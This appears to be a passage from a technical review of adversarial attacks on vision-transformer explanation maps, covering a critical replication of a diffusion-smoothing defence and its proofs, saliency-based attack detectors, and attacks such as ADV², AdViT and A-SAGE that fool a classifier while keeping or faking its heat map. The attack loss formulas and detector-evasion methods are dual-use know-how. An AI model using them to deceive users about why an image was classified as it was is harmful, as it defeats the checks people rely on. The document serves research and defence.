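The masking tests are harder to interpret. Kurek and colleagues ran them on 4,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left out Grad-CAM and LRP because of their long running times. They computed the map for a clean or attacked image and then masked "an input image", which could be either version. Their methods ranked in the same order as in the original study, but the size of the attack made less difference.

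In Hu and colleagues' version, the undefended model's area under the curve is 38% when they hide the most relevant pixels first and 49% when they hide the least relevant first. Their appendix reports zero accuracy for the same kind of model under the standard attack, before any masking. So if they masked attacked images, the model must have classified many of them correctly once part of the image was hidden.

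### Regularities in the original scores

Hu and colleagues report these scores for ViT on ImageNet under attack.

| Method | Classification accuracy | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Rollout | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| TA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
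| TA with DDS | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

With each successive method from raw attention to TA, every map score rises by exactly 0.02 and classification accuracy by exactly 0.01. DDS then adds 0.03 in every column. Kurek and colleagues point out that the same steps recur for Cityscapes and COCO, and that every DeiT score is 0.01 higher than the ViT score and every Swin score 0.02 higher than the ViT score. Only two of the table's 144 entries break the pattern, both for DeiT with DDS on COCO.

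The replication's scores for the same attack have no such steps. Hu and colleagues also rank LRP second among the undefended methods, but it has the lowest mean IoU in the replication. Hu and colleagues' Grad-CAM score under attack, 0.58, is far above the 0.41 that Chefer and colleagues measured without an attack.

In the appendix, Hu and colleagues raise the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 9/255, and the steps disappear. TA's mean IoU on ViT falls from 0.62 to 0.43, and DDS has the lowest average precision of the six methods at the larger budget.

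The accuracy column contains a further problem. PGD works on the label, and the researchers compute the explanation only after the network has made its prediction. For the same network and the same attacked images, classification accuracy must therefore be the same whichever map they draw. In the table it runs from 0.78 to 0.82 for the five undefended methods, and at 9/255 it runs from 0.60 to 0.72. Different random starting points for PGD could cause small differences, but not a regular step of 0.01 in the same order for three networks. (DDS can change the accuracy, because it alters the image before the prediction.)

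An accuracy of 0.82 is also far higher than other researchers have found for undefended transformers. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), these models classified less than 6% of images correctly under PGD. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) shows accuracy falling to zero as the budget and the number of steps grow. Even adversarially trained versions of ViT-B kept only 33% to 38% accuracy on ImageNet in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), after 20 steps of PGD at half of Hu and colleagues' budget.

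Hu and colleagues' own appendix is consistent with these other measurements. There, the undefended model's accuracy is 95.74% on clean images, 2.12% at a budget of 2/255 and zero from 4/255 upwards. All the percentages in that table are multiples of 1/47, which suggests a sample of 47 images, but a small sample can't explain the difference between 82% and zero. A third table, which tests DDS with parts removed, gives 92.1% for the model with neither smoothing nor denoising. Hu and colleagues describe this as performance under attack but don't give the budget.

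Kurek and colleagues could not obtain the full code behind these results. The original paper linked to no official repository, so they used a notebook that one of its authors had published for drawing heat maps. It reproduced the paper's example maps almost exactly, but most of the scripts for the experiments were missing. At the end of January 2025 they wrote to Hu and colleagues, who replied that the notebook was out of date and that they would soon publish the version used for the paper. Kurek and colleagues never received it. In April they asked again and requested a meeting about the settings, but had received no answer when they finished their paper.

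### How denoised diffusion smoothing works

DDS uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Such a model can also remove noise from a real image if the amount of noise matches the level at one of these steps. DDS processes an image $x$ as follows.

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. The default is 8/255, the same as the attack budget.
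2. Find the step $t$ at which the diffusion model expects this much noise. At step $t$ the model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus noise with variance $1-\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is a known constant, so the right step satisfies $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$.
3. Multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and run the diffusion model backwards from step $t$ to remove the noise. Hu and colleagues give 45 backward steps for the default setting.
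4. Pass the cleaned image to the transformer, and compute the prediction and the map as usual.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and combine the maps.

The added noise should mask the fine pattern that PGD adds to the image, and the diffusion model then removes both. Too much noise also destroys real detail. In Hu and colleagues' tests on clean images, ViT's accuracy was 85.2% without DDS, 84.8% with noise of 5/255 and 79.6% with noise of 10/255. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.85 that DDS achieves under attack in the main table, since the default noise of 8/255 should already reduce accuracy somewhat on clean images.

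### What the guarantee covers

Hu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the defended model. They call a transformer faithful within a radius $R$ if two conditions hold for every altered image $x'$ within distance $R$ of the original image $x$. First, the top-$k$ overlap between the attention scores for $x$ and $x'$ must be at least $\beta$. With $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.8$, for example, at least eight of the ten top patches must stay in the top ten. Second, the predicted probabilities for $x$ and $x'$ may differ by at most $\gamma$, measured by Rényi divergence.

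The proof starts from the noise. Adding it turns $x$ and $x'$ into two clouds of possible images whose centres are at most $R$ apart, and the Rényi divergence between the clouds is

$$\frac{\alpha\,\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2} \le \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$, a number above 1, is the order of the divergence and has nothing to do with the $\alpha_t$ above. No later processing can increase this divergence, whether by the diffusion model or by the transformer.

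Suppose we pick one patch at random, with probability equal to its share of the attention. Over many draws of noise, the chance of picking each patch is its average attention. The average maps for $x$ and $x'$ therefore can't diverge more than the distributions of noisy inputs around $x$ and $x'$ do. Pushing a patch out of the top $k$ requires a minimum divergence, which is small when the scores around rank $k$ are close together. If $\sigma$ is large enough to keep the divergence below that minimum, the top-$k$ overlap is guaranteed.

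However, the guarantee doesn't cover the attack used in the experiments. If the defended classifier gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, Hu and colleagues' formula guarantees the label up to a Euclidean distance of about $1.25\sigma$. An attack that changes all 150,528 colour values by the full 8/255 has a length of $388\sigma$. The noise moves the image by only about $\sigma$ along any single direction, including the attacker's, so it can't mask a shift that large. Hu and colleagues' theorem for attacks that limit the change per colour value therefore requires the noise variance to be multiplied by the number of values.

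Hu and colleagues also compute the maps differently in their experiments than in the theorem. They drop the lowest 10% of pixels from each map and take the highest remaining value at each position, whereas the theorem averages over the draws.

### Corrections to the theorems

Kurek and colleagues checked the proofs and revised two theorems. The first originally stated that the predicted class can't change within the radius if $\gamma$ is less than or equal to a certain threshold. Its proof uses a lemma that the divergence must be at least that threshold whenever the top class changes, which doesn't rule out a change when $\gamma$ equals the threshold. For example, an alteration could turn a prediction of 0.6 against 0.4 into a tie. Kurek and colleagues call their argument a counterexample, although it mainly shows a gap in the proof. They close the gap by requiring $\gamma$ to be strictly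 below the threshold, which makes almost no practical difference.

Their objections to the second theorem, which states how much noise is enough, are more serious. One lemma in its proof minimizes the divergence over maps that keep the top-$k$ overlap, but that minimum is zero, because an unchanged map keeps the overlap. The proof needs the smallest divergence that breaks the overlap, and Kurek and colleagues substitute a result of that kind from earlier work on certified explanations. They also object to a condition called "utility robustness", which appears in the proof but not in the definition of a faithful transformer.

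The revised theorem also has faults. As printed, it requires the noise variance to be at most the larger of two quantities, but the proof needs the variance to exceed both, so the guarantee would cover even a model with no noise. The new bound also no longer contains $\gamma$, so it can guarantee that the predicted class stays fixed but not that the probabilities stay within a chosen limit.

Kurek and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind deserves the name "robust" rather than "faithful", since the definition asks only for stability.

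### What DDS restored and what it cost

The replication applied DDS to all five methods and to Attribution Rollout, a newer method from 2022. The table shows the mean IoU under PGD.

| Method | ViT | ViT with DDS | DeiT | DeiT with DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LRP | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
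| TA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

On ViT, the attack lowered TA by 0.10, and DDS recovered 0.06 of that. DDS raised TA more on DeiT, from 0.46 to 0.60, but without a clean run for DeiT we can't tell how much of that gain reversed the attack's effect.

Grad-CAM's gain on ViT must have another source. Its score with DDS (0.47) is higher than its clean score (0.41), so DDS did more than undo the attack. Combining maps from several noisy copies may improve a poor map even on an unattacked image. Running DDS on clean images would separate the two effects, but the replication doesn't include that run for the outline test.

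On DeiT, DDS lowered raw attention's score from 0.44 to 0.38 and barely changed the scores of rollout and LRP. Kurek and colleagues suggest that DDS may help only methods that use gradients. Rollout's result on ViT doesn't fit this explanation, because rollout uses no gradients but gained as much as TA.

The defence is slow. One run of TA over the 4,276 photographs took 56 minutes without DDS and just over 10 hours with it, on half of an A100 graphics processor. Estimated emissions rose from 98 to 471 grams of carbon dioxide. These runs used only two draws of noise per image, while Hu and colleagues mention 100,000 repetitions as an example of how to increase robustness further.

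Hu and colleagues call DDS fast, at about 0.32 seconds per image. In the replication, it adds an average of 3.9 seconds per draw. In the original timings, 8 backward steps take 0.318 seconds and 193 take 0.333, a surprisingly small difference if each step needs its own pass through the diffusion model. Kurek and colleagues reject the claim that DDS is efficient enough for large-scale use.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

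In the replication, Kurek and colleagues run PGD on an image before applying DDS, so the attacker optimises against the plain transformer without accounting for the noise or the diffusion model. The gains in the table therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or ignores it.

Aldahdooh and colleagues warn that adapted attacks can easily fool defences that clean an image before classification. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If one step has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a simple approximation when computing the attack. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Kurek and colleagues report using these techniques against the maps.

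Hu and colleagues ran PGD directly on the defended classifier to check the size of the guaranteed region. Among images that were safe within the radius $R$, the attack succeeded on 23% at $1.5R$ and on 64% at $2R$. They take this as evidence that the guarantee is tight. The results also show that an attack aimed at the defended model can often succeed a short way outside the guaranteed region. By the calculation above, a budget of 8/255 normally lies far outside it.

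The accuracy of DDS at 8/255 must then come mostly from the diffusion model. In the appendix's sample of 47 images, adding noise without denoising left accuracy at zero at this budget. Diffusion-based cleaning alone raised it to 81%, and the full method to 83%, a difference of one image. The appendix also reports 83% under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, but doesn't specify whether the attacks took DDS into account.

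### Stability under random noise

The August 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It measured stability by max-sensitivity, using three randomly altered copies of each image rather than an attack. It did not include TA.

| Method | Max-sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Max-sensitivity, ResNet-50 |
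|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.09 | not applicable |
| AttnLRP | 0.93 | not applicable |
| Grad-CAM | 1.94 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.18 | 0.19 |

Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were almost flat. The highest point of a rollout map fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a randomly chosen point.

The value for Grad-CAM++ comes mostly from a few extreme images. This variant of Grad-CAM weights each position by a ratio of higher-order derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the instability to the ratio's denominator, which can come close to zero when attention links every patch to every other. When they repeated the measurement on 100 images, the median was 2.03, the mean was 18.1 and the worst image reached 523.

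Plain Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the software. In the repeat, which used a different implementation, its mean on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94. This sevenfold difference supports Wall and colleagues' warning that "Grad-CAM on a transformer" can refer to many different maps.

These scores don't predict what happens under PGD. The effects of random changes on a logit mostly cancel, while an attacker can choose changes whose effects all add up. If the logit is equally sensitive to every colour value, the attacker moves it about 388 times as far as typical random noise of the same size. Random noise of this size also rarely changes the label, and three noisy copies are unlikely to include one close to the worst case.

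The two kinds of test rank the methods differently. Rollout was about twenty times as stable as Grad-CAM under noise, but PGD reduced Rollout's agreement with the outlines and left Grad-CAM's unchanged. This may be partly because Kurek and colleagues turn maps into outlines by selecting every pixel above the map's mean. In a nearly flat map, most patches lie close to the mean, so changes that barely affect max-sensitivity can move many of them across the threshold.

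## Detecting attacks from changes in the map

If an attack on the label also disturbs the explanation map, a strange map could reveal the attack. The experiments above compare the map of an attacked image with the map of the clean image or with a hand-drawn outline. A detector in everyday use has neither. It receives only a single image that may have been attacked, so it needs another standard for what the map should look like.

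The first detectors learned from both clean and attacked images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, trained a classifier to separate the two, using the images together with their saliency maps. *ML-LOO* (2019) uses simple statistics of how much the scores within a map vary. Detectors trained this way need attacked images in advance and may miss a kind of attack they haven't seen, so later researchers tried to build detectors from clean images alone.

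### Learning the normal map for each class

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, built a detector for MNIST digits. They computed a plain gradient map for every training image and sorted the maps by predicted digit. For each digit they trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses the 784 values of a map to 64 and then reconstructs the map from them. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary maps should reconstruct an unusual one badly, so the detector flags an image when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

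If PGD makes a network classify a 3 as an 8, this detector compares the new map with the maps of ordinary 8s. The change of class makes a predicted-class comparison hard to interpret, but it helps this detector because a map for the class "8" on a picture of a 3 may well look odd.

Ko and Lim measured success by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), the average AUC was 0.994 for PGD and 0.958 for the one-step FGSM. The test contained only clean digits and successful attacks, so it doesn't show whether the detector would also flag unattacked digits that are smudged or noisy. Digits on a plain background also vary much less than photographs.

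### Detectors that use Grad-CAM

In *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers for Trustworthy Edge Computing*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations can reveal perturbations against vision transformers. They applied Grad-CAM to a transformer and observed different maps for clean and attacked images. They describe an attacked image as a "feature shift" of the input data that leads to an "attention deviation" in the model. They use this deviation to detect attacks.

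A Grad-CAM map also depends on gradients and can change while the attention weights hardly do, so a changed map does not by itself show that attention has changed. For detection, the difference between the clean and attacked maps of one image must be distinguishable from the ordinary variation between clean images. The size of that variation depends on which of the many transformer versions of Grad-CAM the detector uses. In the replication by Kurek and colleagues, PGD left Grad-CAM's agreement with object outlines almost unchanged on ViT-B/16, so a detector based on that agreement would have failed.

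*A Generalized Framework for Adversarial Attack Detection and Prevention* (Sim and Song, 2025) describes a detector for convolutional networks that uses a second label in place of the missing clean copy.

1. The classifier predicts label A for the image.
2. An autoencoder rebuilds the image, and a second classifier predicts label B from the result. Sim and Song trained this pair on clean and attacked images so that it would recover the correct label.
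3. Grad-CAM produces one map for label A and one for label B, and the detector takes the ten highest points of each.
4. The silhouette coefficient measures how well the two groups of points separate. For a point whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own group and $b$ to the other group, it is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The detector flags the image if the average over all 20 points is above zero.

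On CIFAR-10, the best version for ResNet18 classified 94.4% of images correctly as clean or PGD-attacked, but the maps may contribute little to this figure. In Sim and Song's main description, both maps explain the same input image. If they also come from the same network, they are identical whenever A and B agree. Each point then has an identical point in the other group, so its distances to the two groups have the same total. Since $a$ is that total divided by 9 and $b$ is the total divided by 10, the coefficient is exactly −0.1 and the detector doesn't flag the image. In that case, the detector can flag an image only when the labels differ, and the maps can only prevent some of those flags.

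The failures that Sim and Song describe fit this reading. Their detector missed attacks when rebuilding the image did not restore the right label, and its false alarms came mainly from similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They don't report how well comparing the labels alone would have worked, but they did test feature squeezing, an older method that compares predictions for an image and a filtered copy without using a map. On VGG16, feature squeezing caught 99% of PGD images, but its overall accuracy was 84.6%, against 93.3% for their method. This is some evidence for their design, though the two methods also clean the image differently.

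Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the negative values that Grad-CAM discards and use the ratio of positive to negative contributions in a vision transformer's map to flag attacked images. This needs no retraining, but the ratio doesn't measure location, so it could miss an attack that moves the highlighted region without changing the ratio.

### Maps compared with other internal signals

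*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) scores a map and another internal signal separately, which allows a more direct comparison. It hides a random half of the image's patches and uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained on clean images, to fill them in from the rest. The transformer then processes both the original and the rebuilt image. One detector measures the Euclidean distance between the two images' attention rollout maps, and the other measures the distance between their class tokens. A large distance counts as a sign of attack.

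The table gives the AUC of each detector. Besides PGD, it includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small total change that fools the network, and Patch-Fool, which alters only four patches but can change them by any amount.

| Model and images | Attack | Rollout map | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| ViT-B/16, Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 0.995 | 1.000 |
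| DeiT, Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| CaiT, Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Tiny-ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.942 | 0.989 |
| ViT-B/16, Tiny-ImageNet | Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.780 |

The map alone is enough to detect PGD on ViT-B/16. On CaiT, a transformer that adds its class token only in the later layers, the map is a much weaker signal than the token. Patch-Fool, an attack that targets attention, is clearly easier to detect from the map than from the token for ViT-B/16 on Tiny-ImageNet, but harder for DeiT (0.896 with the map against 0.998 with the token) and CaiT (0.687 against 0.901).

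Much of the success against PGD comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same autoencoder's reconstruction error reached an AUC of 0.899 without any map or token. The perturbation budget there was 0.06, about 15/255, which is easier to notice than the common 8/255. Sun and colleagues chose the layer for both detectors by testing on FGSM images. For Tiny-ImageNet they chose the second of twelve layers, so that rollout map shows how information mixes early in the network but little about the final decision.

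In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) add random noise to an image and measure how much its logits and Integrated Gradients map change. They expect noise to disturb attacked images more than clean ones when the images are digits. For more complex images, such as those in CIFAR-10, they argue that noise should disturb clean images more, because attacked ones already lie outside the region the network learned from. A detector that flags large changes could therefore catch attacked digits but flag clean CIFAR-10 images. On average, *PASA* beat four other detectors by 14% in AUC on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet, but these scores combine the maps with the logits, so they don't show how well the maps work alone.

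Explanation maps helped motivate the detector in *PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), but the detector does not use them. The researchers drew attention rollout and gradient rollout maps for example images. Their formula for gradient rollout follows TA but omits the step that sets negative products to zero. On a clean picture of an eagle, both methods highlighted the head and beak. Under attack, gradient rollout emphasised the edges of the picture instead. The paper gives no score for this change, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often.

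The *PROTEGO* detector is a single linear layer that receives the class token's features from the transformer. Wu, Pan and colleagues trained it on clean and attacked ImageNet pictures, so unlike *ViTGuard* it needs examples of attacks. With PGD at a budget of 0.0625 (about 16/255) and ten steps, the AUC was 0.998 on ViT-B/16, 0.967 on ViT-B/32 and 1 on DeiT-Tiny. Two scores for ViT-B/32, 0.925 for BIM and 0.931 for Patch-Fool, contradict the abstract's claim that every score is above 0.95.

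It is also unclear how the detector would work on a new image. Wu, Pan and colleagues describe subtracting the features of the clean image from those of the attacked one, but acknowledge that this is often not applicable. If the detector still needs this step after training, it can't be used without a clean copy of the image, which a real user would not have.

### False alarms

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-tested AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. AmI strengthens the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags the image if this changes the predicted person. With the default setting, it caught 61% of images attacked with BIM, compared with the published 90%. Ma and Ye could match the published rates only by tuning one number separately for each attack.

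Tuning can cause many false alarms. When Ma and Ye tuned AmI for the Carlini–Wagner attack, it flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the network. It also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 that had not, or 92%. (These were images from failed attacks, which Ma and Ye count as benign, and not untouched photographs.)

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacked. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean images. It then flags 95 attacked images and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

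In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Sim and Song's tests are close to that balance for attacks that nearly always succeed. In the invented service, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%, with no loss of detections, for about half of the alarms to be real. An AUC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over all thresholds, most of which allow far more false alarms. A detector with many false alarms could still be useful if an alarm only triggers a slower second check.

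### Attackers who know about the detector

The detection rates above come from attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. They show that ordinary attacks, including PGD, leave a statistical trace in maps and other internal signals. An attacker who includes the map in the loss may be able to remove that trace. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes ADV², an attack that evades detection by keeping the map close to the clean image's map.

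Wu, Pan and colleagues write that *PROTEGO* withstands attackers who adapt to it, but none of their experiments includes one. Ko and Lim test only standard attacks on the classifier. Sim and Song add AutoAttack and still detect over 93% of the attacked images. AutoAttack is strong against classifiers, but it isn't designed to mislead the detector. They also use a budget of 0.3, almost ten times 8/255.

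Sun and colleagues tested *ViTGuard* against an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of it. They added two terms to the Carlini–Wagner loss to keep the attention and the class token similar between the attacked image and its rebuilt version at every transformer block. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 55.8% | 42.4% |
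| Both detectors, 1% false alarms | 24.3% | 11.6% |
| Both detectors, 5% false alarms | 6.7% | 5.6% |

Because it must also avoid detection, the adaptive attack fools the classifier less often than the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, which leaves these transformers with less than 0.3% accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack fails. That seems too strong at a 1% false-alarm rate, where about 44% of the attacks that fool the classifier on CIFAR-100 also get past both detectors. A 5% rate reduces this share to 12%, but at that rate fewer than 2% of the invented service's alarms were real.

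Sun and colleagues point out that choosing the hidden patches at random makes the attack harder to optimise. Averaging gradients over many draws, as described above for random defences, might give a stronger attack than the one in the table.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues also tested *PASA* against an attacker who knew about it. They report that it remained competitive with other detectors and that attacking the prediction and the map together required more computation. Neither adaptive test involved Grad-CAM or TA, because *ViTGuard* uses rollout and *PASA* uses Integrated Gradients.

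## Experiments with attacks aimed at the map itself

To control the explanation map as well as the label, an attacker adds a map term to the PGD loss. Let $t$ be the label the attacker wants, $p_t(x)$ its probability, $M(x)$ the map of image $x$, and $m$ the map the attacker would like a user to see. The attack then minimises

$$-\log p_t(x) + \lambda\,\|M(x) - m\|_2^2$$

with the same small steps and projections as before. The first term falls as the label $t$ becomes more probable, and the second falls as the map approaches $m$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the map counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives plain PGD with a chosen label.

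Different choices of $t$ and $m$ give the explanation-preserving, dual and prediction-preserving attacks.

### Keeping the Grad-CAM map in place

ADV², from Zhang and colleagues' *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, is an early example. The researchers took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, chose a random wrong label for each, and allowed changes of about 8/255. They tested the attack on maps from plain gradients, CAM, MASK and RTS. MASK searches for a small region whose removal sharply lowers the probability of the class, while RTS uses a separately trained network to predict such a region in one pass.

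ADV² produced the chosen label for 96% to 100% of the photographs, about as often as plain PGD. The table gives the average absolute difference per pixel between the clean and attacked maps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Map | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, ADV² | DenseNet-169, PGD | DenseNet-169, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
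| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

An appendix also tests Grad-CAM. Plain PGD and ADV² both succeeded on every image, and the average map difference was 0.22 under PGD and 0.07 under ADV². Zhang and colleagues don't name the network for this test, but it was almost certainly ResNet-50, because the two PGD distances for Grad-CAM (0.22, and 0.28 as a root mean square) match those for CAM on ResNet-50, while DenseNet-169 gave 0.31 and 0.36. ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling, so CAM and Grad-CAM should produce the same map on it.

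Each map is computed for the class the network predicts, so the 0.22 for plain PGD includes the effect of switching from the true class to a random one. The attack may have changed the true-class map much less. ADV² has to compensate for the same switch, so if the new label is "airliner", the attack must make the "airliner" map resemble the clean "boxer" map.

### Why Grad-CAM is easy to steer

In a network with global average pooling, an attacker who wants a high "airliner" logit has to raise the average of the "airliner" map but can choose where to raise it.

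In the two-class example above, the true class had a clean map of (4, 1, 0, −1) and a logit of 1, and the wrong class had a clean map of (−1, 0, 0, 1) and a logit of 0. Suppose a joint attack leaves the true class's map unchanged and changes the wrong class's map to (8, 2, 0, −2). The wrong class's logit, which is the average of its map, rises to 2, so the label flips. After ReLU and rescaling, the true class's clean map and the wrong class's attacked map are both (1, 0.25, 0, 0), so a user who looks only at the map for the predicted label sees no change.

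The lower bound by Boopathy and colleagues doesn't prevent this. It compares each class's map with the clean map for the same class, and the wrong class's map has changed a great deal. But a user who never asked for the clean "airliner" map can't notice the change. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar limit for Integrated Gradients in a two-class setting, where the total change in the map must be at least as large as the rise in the wrong label's probability. That limit also applies to the maps of one fixed class.

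Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of ADV² to a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that each explanation method captures only part of a network's behaviour. The example shows that an attack can succeed without such a gap. The attacked map still averages to the logit for the wrong class, "airliner", and correctly locates the evidence for that class, which the attack has placed on the dog. The user wrongly infers that evidence located on a dog must be evidence for a dog.

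In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a randomly placed rectangle or circle as the target for the map, with full strength inside the shape and zero outside. The attacked CAM maps differed on average by only 0.04 from this target and by 0.50 from the clean maps, and the network still gave the chosen label every time. The attack controlled plain gradient maps less closely, with differences of 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the clean map.

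The formulas may explain why gradient maps are harder to steer than CAM and Grad-CAM maps. With global average pooling, the weights of CAM and Grad-CAM are constant, so steering the map requires only the first derivatives of the feature maps. Steering a gradient map requires second derivatives of the output. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that an attack that uses gradients to change the label can't easily leave those gradients unchanged.

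### The same goal on Transformer Attribution

*Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdViT, a similar attack on vision transformers. AdViT targets two kinds of map. The first, called the "Transformer Interpreter", is TA under another name, since its formula combines gradients with relevance scores and the researchers cite Chefer, Gur and Wolf's first paper for it. The second is IA-RED², which scores patches with small networks added to the transformer and drops the uninformative patches.

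AdViT's map term is the squared difference from the clean map. Its label term measures the prediction at the end of the network and also after every earlier block, by passing that block's tokens to the final classifier. (As printed, minimising the label term would make the true label more likely, so its sign must be a slip.)

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, nine transformers and a budget of about 8/255. AdViT changed the label every time, and the IoU between the clean and attacked maps was above 0.8 for every transformer and both kinds of map. If the highlighted regions are equal in size, an IoU of 0.8 means that about 89% of the highlighted patches stayed highlighted after the attack.

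Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that plain PGD gave much lower overlap, but they show the values only in a plot. They report an IoU of about 0.40 for Square, an attack that changes the label by random search without gradients, and about 0.80 for a version of AdViT that also had no access to the target model's gradients.

The paper doesn't specify the threshold above which a patch counts as highlighted, so the 0.40 is hard to interpret. If each map highlights half of the patches, two unrelated maps have an expected IoU of about 0.33, and 0.40 would be close to chance. If each highlights a fifth, the expected IoU is about 0.11, and 0.40 would mean that much of the map survived. AdViT's 0.8 is well above chance in both cases.

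The comparison with other attacks may also depend on tuning. On ViT-B, the wrong label's average probability was 0.55 after plain PGD and 0.97 after AdViT. Zhang and colleagues' PGD reached 1.0 on ResNet-50, though it targeted a chosen label and took many more steps. ADV² also preserved the maps less well than AdViT in this comparison, although it has its own map term and kept CAM maps nearly intact in its original tests.

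The paper doesn't explain how TA was applied to Swin. The matrices that TA multiplies must all cover the same tokens, but Swin computes attention within windows and merges tokens between stages, so TA must be adapted to work on Swin. The results for ViT and DeiT don't have this problem.

### Changing the label and the map together

Zheng, Li and Liu, in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, presented a dual attack on vision transformers at the AAAI conference in 2026. They call it A-SAGE, and its loss has three aims:

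- to make the true label less likely than some other label;
- to spread each token's attention more evenly over the image, by raising its entropy;
- to change the AttnLRP map, by lowering the average relevance of the patches that scored highest on the clean image and raising the average relevance of all the others.

The researchers used 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class, that every model in the study classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual 8/255.

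The A-SAGE experiments mainly measured how often an image altered to fool one model also fooled others. A-SAGE images made with the transformer CaiT-S fooled ViT-B in 79.4% of cases, DeiT-B in 91.2% and the convolutional network ResNet-50 in 49.7%. No other attack using CaiT-S fooled ViT-B more than 16.7% of the time. A-SAGE did less well with ViT-B as the source, fooling DeiT-B in 46.0% of cases, and five other attacks fooled it more often.

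These rates count wrong labels and don't measure the maps. Zheng and colleagues also ran the attack with parts of the loss removed, using a version of DeiT as the source model. The attack fooled the transformers in an average of 76.0% of cases with only the label term and 83.0% with all three terms.

The paper describes these as averages over models the attacker couldn't access, but the 83.0% matches the individual results only if it includes the source model, which the attack fooled every time. Without the source model, the average is 80.6%. If the label term alone also fooled the source model every time, its average on the other transformers was about 72.5%. None of the nine rival attacks averaged more than about 60% on the same models. Most of A-SAGE's lead therefore seems to come from its label term, with the attention and map terms adding about eight points.

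### Are the false maps plausible?

Nothing in the loss ensures that the attack produces what Zheng and colleagues claim it does, a "coherent but false attention map" that appears to justify the wrong label. In the earlier four-patch example, the clean map was (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), and the first two patches showed the dog. Two possible attacked maps are (0.10, 0.10, 0.80, 0) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.40). In both, the dog patches average 0.10 and the background patches average 0.40, so the map term is the same. It doesn't distinguish one bright spot from relevance scattered over the whole background, and the wrong label doesn't appear in it. The attention term may even work against a compact highlight, since it rewards spreading.

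The published algorithm also computes the AttnLRP map for the true label at every step, so for a picture of an espresso, it pushes relevance for "espresso" into the background. A user who sees the label "eggnog" would want the "eggnog" map, which no term in the loss controls directly.

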